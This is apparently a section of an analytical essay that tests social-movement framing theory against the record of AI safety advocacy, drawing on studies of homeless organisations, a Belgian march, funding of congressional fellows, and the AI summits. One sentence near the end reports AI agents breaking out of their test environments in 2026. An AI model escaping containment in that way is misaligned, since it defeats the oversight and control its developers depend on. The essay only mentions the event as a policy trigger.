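Researchers mostly interview prominent activists or read newspapers and pamphlets, so they mainly see how leaders frame an issue. They then write as though leaders mobilise people by "pushing the appropriate rhetorical button". Researchers studying AI safety could easily make the same mistake, because Amodei's essays are much easier to access than PauseAI volunteers' conversations.

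Benford also criticized framing researchers, himself included, for writing about activists as "Spock-like beings" without emotions. In 1986 a colleague, Raymond Schmitt, had pointed out that Snow and Benford's data were full of hate, joy and suffering, which their theory ignored. That gap is serious if anger drives people to act over AI, as the British trial suggests it might, because none of the six resonance factors refers to anger.

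Snow and Benford have a good reply to the charge that they treat frames as objects. They say framing is an activity that happens between people in meetings and arguments, where anyone can watch it. Oliver and Johnston answered in *Breaking the Frame* (2000) that most research in this tradition still describes frames as things. Snow and Benford had already conceded that too few scholars observe framing as it happens. This is probably because such fieldwork takes a long time.

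### Beliefs that people have to learn

In *What a Good Idea! Ideologies and Frames in Social Movement Research*, Oliver and Johnston's best example of how a frame differs from an ideology is abortion in the United States. Both sides borrowed the language of civil rights, one for the fetus and the other for the woman. They shared this frame but held opposed ideologies, which included Catholic doctrine about sex and procreation and the feminist belief that women must control their own bodies. An analyst who treats a frame as an ideology cannot describe how the two sides could share a frame but not an ideology.

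Oliver and Johnston also think that framing theory makes persuasion look too much like marketing. A frame may appeal to someone within a minute, but people have to learn an ideology, usually over a long time and with other people. In the 1980s, Brazilian campaigners against dams moved from defending their land to defending the environment. The shift took long debates and political education, and it changed the campaigners' own beliefs as well as how they presented their cause.

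Effective altruism has also spread through university reading groups and courses. A message test that shows strangers a few sentences cannot measure how a year of these meetings affects a student who later takes a job in government.

Snow and Benford reply that few people's beliefs are as coherent as the word "ideology" implies. Most people hold values that contradict one another, and a frame can draw on some of them and not others. This describes the general public well but is less true of AI safety researchers, many of whom can set out their argument premise by premise.

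### Clear frames and vague ones

Framing theorists usually say that an effective frame is clear and consistent and names an opponent. Polletta and Chen, in *Narrative and Social Movements*, call such claims "more asserted than empirically tested". They point out that good stories depend on gaps and ambiguity, and that a story loses its power to persuade when the message is too explicit.

Polletta had earlier studied the Black students who sat in at segregated lunch counters in 1960. The students described the protests as spontaneous, something that spread like a fever. This account played down a good deal of planning and left the cause unexplained. Polletta thought the mystery helped draw other students in. In 2006 she and M. Kai Ho argued more generally that ambiguous frames sometimes work better than clear ones.

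The homeless organisations that Cress and Snow studied did better with precise complaints about shelters than with vague ones about homelessness. Vagueness could still help a movement recruit supporters, which is a different kind of success. A student deciding whether to join a protest can interpret a vague message in whatever way suits her, but a shelter manager who is willing to help needs to know what to change. The 2023 statement on extinction collected signatures partly because it was vague, but California's legislators could not have written a law that vague.

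### Fifteen homeless organisations

Benford and Snow called Cress and Snow's 2000 study of homeless people's organisations the one systematic test of whether framing helps movements get what they want. Cress and Snow recorded whether each of 15 organisations in eight American cities had six advantages: a viable organisation, disruptive tactics, sympathetic allies, support within city government, a clear diagnosis and a clear remedy. Thiem, who compiled the coded data for other researchers, lists the four results Cress and Snow looked for: representation, resources, rights and relief.

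Cress and Snow then found six combinations of advantages that led to these results. The most common advantage was a clear diagnosis, a clear remedy or both, and no other appeared in more than three of the combinations.

This is good evidence that framing matters, and it covers organisations that gained little as well as those that gained a lot. But six yes-or-no advantages can combine in 64 ways, and 15 organisations can cover at most 15 of them, so the outcomes of at least 49 combinations are unknown.

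Money also matters earlier than these results suggest. In *Mobilization at the Margins* (1996), Cress and Snow found that benefactors affected both the tactics of such groups and their viability. A group that cannot keep going has little chance to refine its diagnosis.

Benford and Snow also cite research by Walsh and colleagues on campaigns against waste incinerators. Opponents who argued early for recycling could appeal to more people than opponents who just didn't want an incinerator nearby. The researchers thought this choice of argument might matter more than how prosperous, organised or discontented the local community was.

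### Agreeing with a protest and going to it

De Vydt and Ketelaars (2020), in *Linking consensus to action*, tested whether agreement with a frame leads people to protest. They followed 2,646 supporters of Hart boven Hard, a Belgian coalition opposed to the government, before and after its march in Brussels in March 2016. In the weeks beforehand, they asked supporters what the problem was, who was to blame, what should be done and who should do it. Coders compared the answers with 76 points in the organisers' platform.

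After allowing for factors such as age, political interest and social ties, De Vydt and Ketelaars estimated how agreement affected an otherwise average supporter:

| | No matching points | Five or more |
|---|---|---|
| Definitely planned to go | 34% | 50% |
| Might go | 39% | 29% |
| Did not plan to go | 27% | 21% |
| Went | 28% | 37% |

The last row follows almost entirely from the others. Of those who planned to go, 70 per cent went, compared with 13 per cent of those who said they might and 1 per cent of those who said no. Greater agreement moved 16 people in every 100 into the first group, 10 out of the second and 6 out of the third:

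extra marchers per 100 ≈ (16 × 0.70) − (10 × 0.13) − (6 × 0.01) ≈ 10

This is close to the difference of 9 in the table. Agreement made people more likely to plan to go, but among people with the same plans, those who agreed were no more likely to turn up.

A personal invitation mattered far more than agreement. Removing invitation from the statistical model of people's plans reduced the model's fit by 0.072, while removing agreement reduced it by 0.006.

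Everyone in the sample had already signed the coalition's declaration, so agreement may matter more earlier, when people first become sympathisers. But the count of matching points favours people who write long answers, and keen supporters may write more. When De Vydt and Ketelaars instead used the share of each answer that matched, the link with people's plans to go was weaker, and the link with whether they went was not statistically significant.

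### Who chose the civil rights frame

The American civil rights movement's language of rights is the usual example of a frame so appealing that other movements borrowed it, including those for women, gay people and animals. The frame might seem to have won within the civil rights movement because it suited American ideals.

Steve Valocchi, whom Benford and Snow quote, found in 1996 that the contest between the frames of the movement's organisations was decided by who controlled the funding, who won favour with political elites and whom those elites repressed, rather than by cultural appeal. If he is right, some alternatives lost before the wider public had much chance to judge them.

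Donors and politicians are audiences too, however, and they may have favoured the rights frame because it matched their own values. Money is also hard to separate from persuasion in AI safety, where Jaan Tallinn became a major donor after reading Yudkowsky's essays. Even so, framing an issue to persuade a few very rich people is a different task from framing it to draw large crowds to a protest.

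### Three rival explanations

Framing theory's rivals make different predictions about when officials should take up warnings about AI, and each could turn out to be wrong:

| Explanation | What should change uptake | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Framing | A new message, or an audience with different values | Uptake jumps although neither has changed |
| Money and placed staff | Advocates' allies gain or lose official posts | A policy survives after they leave |
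| Better AI | AI systems do something new in public | AI improves and officials lose interest |
| Political openings | An election, or a rival country's progress | The change comes before the opening |

The case that money mattered rests partly on an October 2023 Politico report that the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit funded by Open Philanthropy, was paying the salaries of fellows who worked on AI in congressional offices and federal agencies. Horizon denied promoting particular policies. That may be true, but a fellow who already worried about extinction would not need instructions to raise the issue. Technology companies also helped fund congressional fellows, through a scientific association.

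It is harder to show what the fellows achieved. In May 2024 Frazier saw the AI safety community's influence in a Senate working group's plan for AI, which had a section on safeguarding against risks. But the plan was better known for its emphasis on innovation, and senators could have learned about the risks from other sources, such as newspapers.

The change of government on 20 January 2025 is a better test. If access alone explained the advocates' success, their policies should have left with Biden's officials. Most did, including the duty to report large training runs, but Trump still wanted DNA orders screened. Framing theory predicts this selective survival, since fear of bioterrorism, unlike fear of rogue machines, suited the new administration. But access might also explain it, because biosecurity specialists had their own contacts in government.

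If better AI prompted governments to act, the obvious turning point is 30 November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. Advocates had been making much the same argument since 2014, but before then no government had set up an institute to test AI for catastrophic risks. Britain and the United States both announced one within a year of ChatGPT's release. Britain had set up its AI taskforce before the Center for AI Safety compared AI to pandemics, so that comparison cannot have been the reason for the taskforce.

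A framing theorist could answer that ChatGPT made the old message more credible, because a frame's fit with events is one of the factors in its resonance. This answer has a precedent in Mooney and Hunt's history of American farmers' movements, cited by Benford and Snow, in which some of the movements' frames lost their appeal as the farm economy changed. But if every event that helps a frame counts as part of its resonance, no event can be evidence against the theory.

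Improvements in AI cannot be the whole explanation either. Models improved greatly between the Bletchley summit of November 2023 and the Paris summit of February 2025, yet governments became less interested in safety. The United States and Britain declined to sign the Paris declaration.

Politics explains the Paris summit better than framing theory does. Trump had won the American election three months earlier, and in January the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a model that rivalled the best American ones at a much lower price. But Trump's victory can't explain why the name "AI Action Summit" left out the word "safety", because the French hosts chose it before the election. They had their own political motive, which was to attract investment in France's AI industry.

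DeepSeek's model is evidence that better AI does not automatically help safety advocates. It was a clear advance, but Trump called it a "wake-up call" for American industry and took it as a reason to compete harder. When AI agents broke out of their test environments in 2026, Newsom took that as a reason to study a kill switch. The two events were very different, so framing need not explain the whole contrast. But a new capability does not determine how people should respond to it, and people who already had a race frame or a safety frame were ready to propose a response.

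### Officials do not join

Snow and colleagues had in mind recruits who volunteer their time for a cause that may succeed or fail without them, so organisers must give them reasons to take part. An official who meets an AI safety advocate does so as part of a paid job.

Average persuasion rates are also less useful with such small audiences. A message that persuades 5 per cent of a city can fill a square, but a message with the same average effect may persuade none of the ten officials drafting a rule. It matters much more who those officials are and whether one of them already knows the advocate.

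Officials can also back an advocate's policy with little frame alignment, as Senator Cotton did with chips that report their location.

An official may accept the frame and still be unable to use it. Polletta and Chen describe how a judge may expect women to testify about their own experiences of discrimination, although individual stories may be unable to document the kind at issue. Similarly, a regulator cannot enforce "mitigate the risk of extinction", but it can enforce a duty on anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations. None of the four alignment processes describes the work of the specialists who turned the fear of extinction into a compute threshold.

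Cress and Snow's study of homeless organisations is closer to the AI case than most framing research, because those organisations needed both recruits and concessions from people in authority. But they were outsiders, and some used disruptive protest, while AI safety advocates often had allies among the decision-makers.

The Belgian finding about invitations may apply best to AI safety advocacy. ControlAI may have succeeded with British parliamentarians as much because it asked them as because it warned about extinction. The group could test this by having the same staff make the same request with different arguments, randomly assigned to each meeting.
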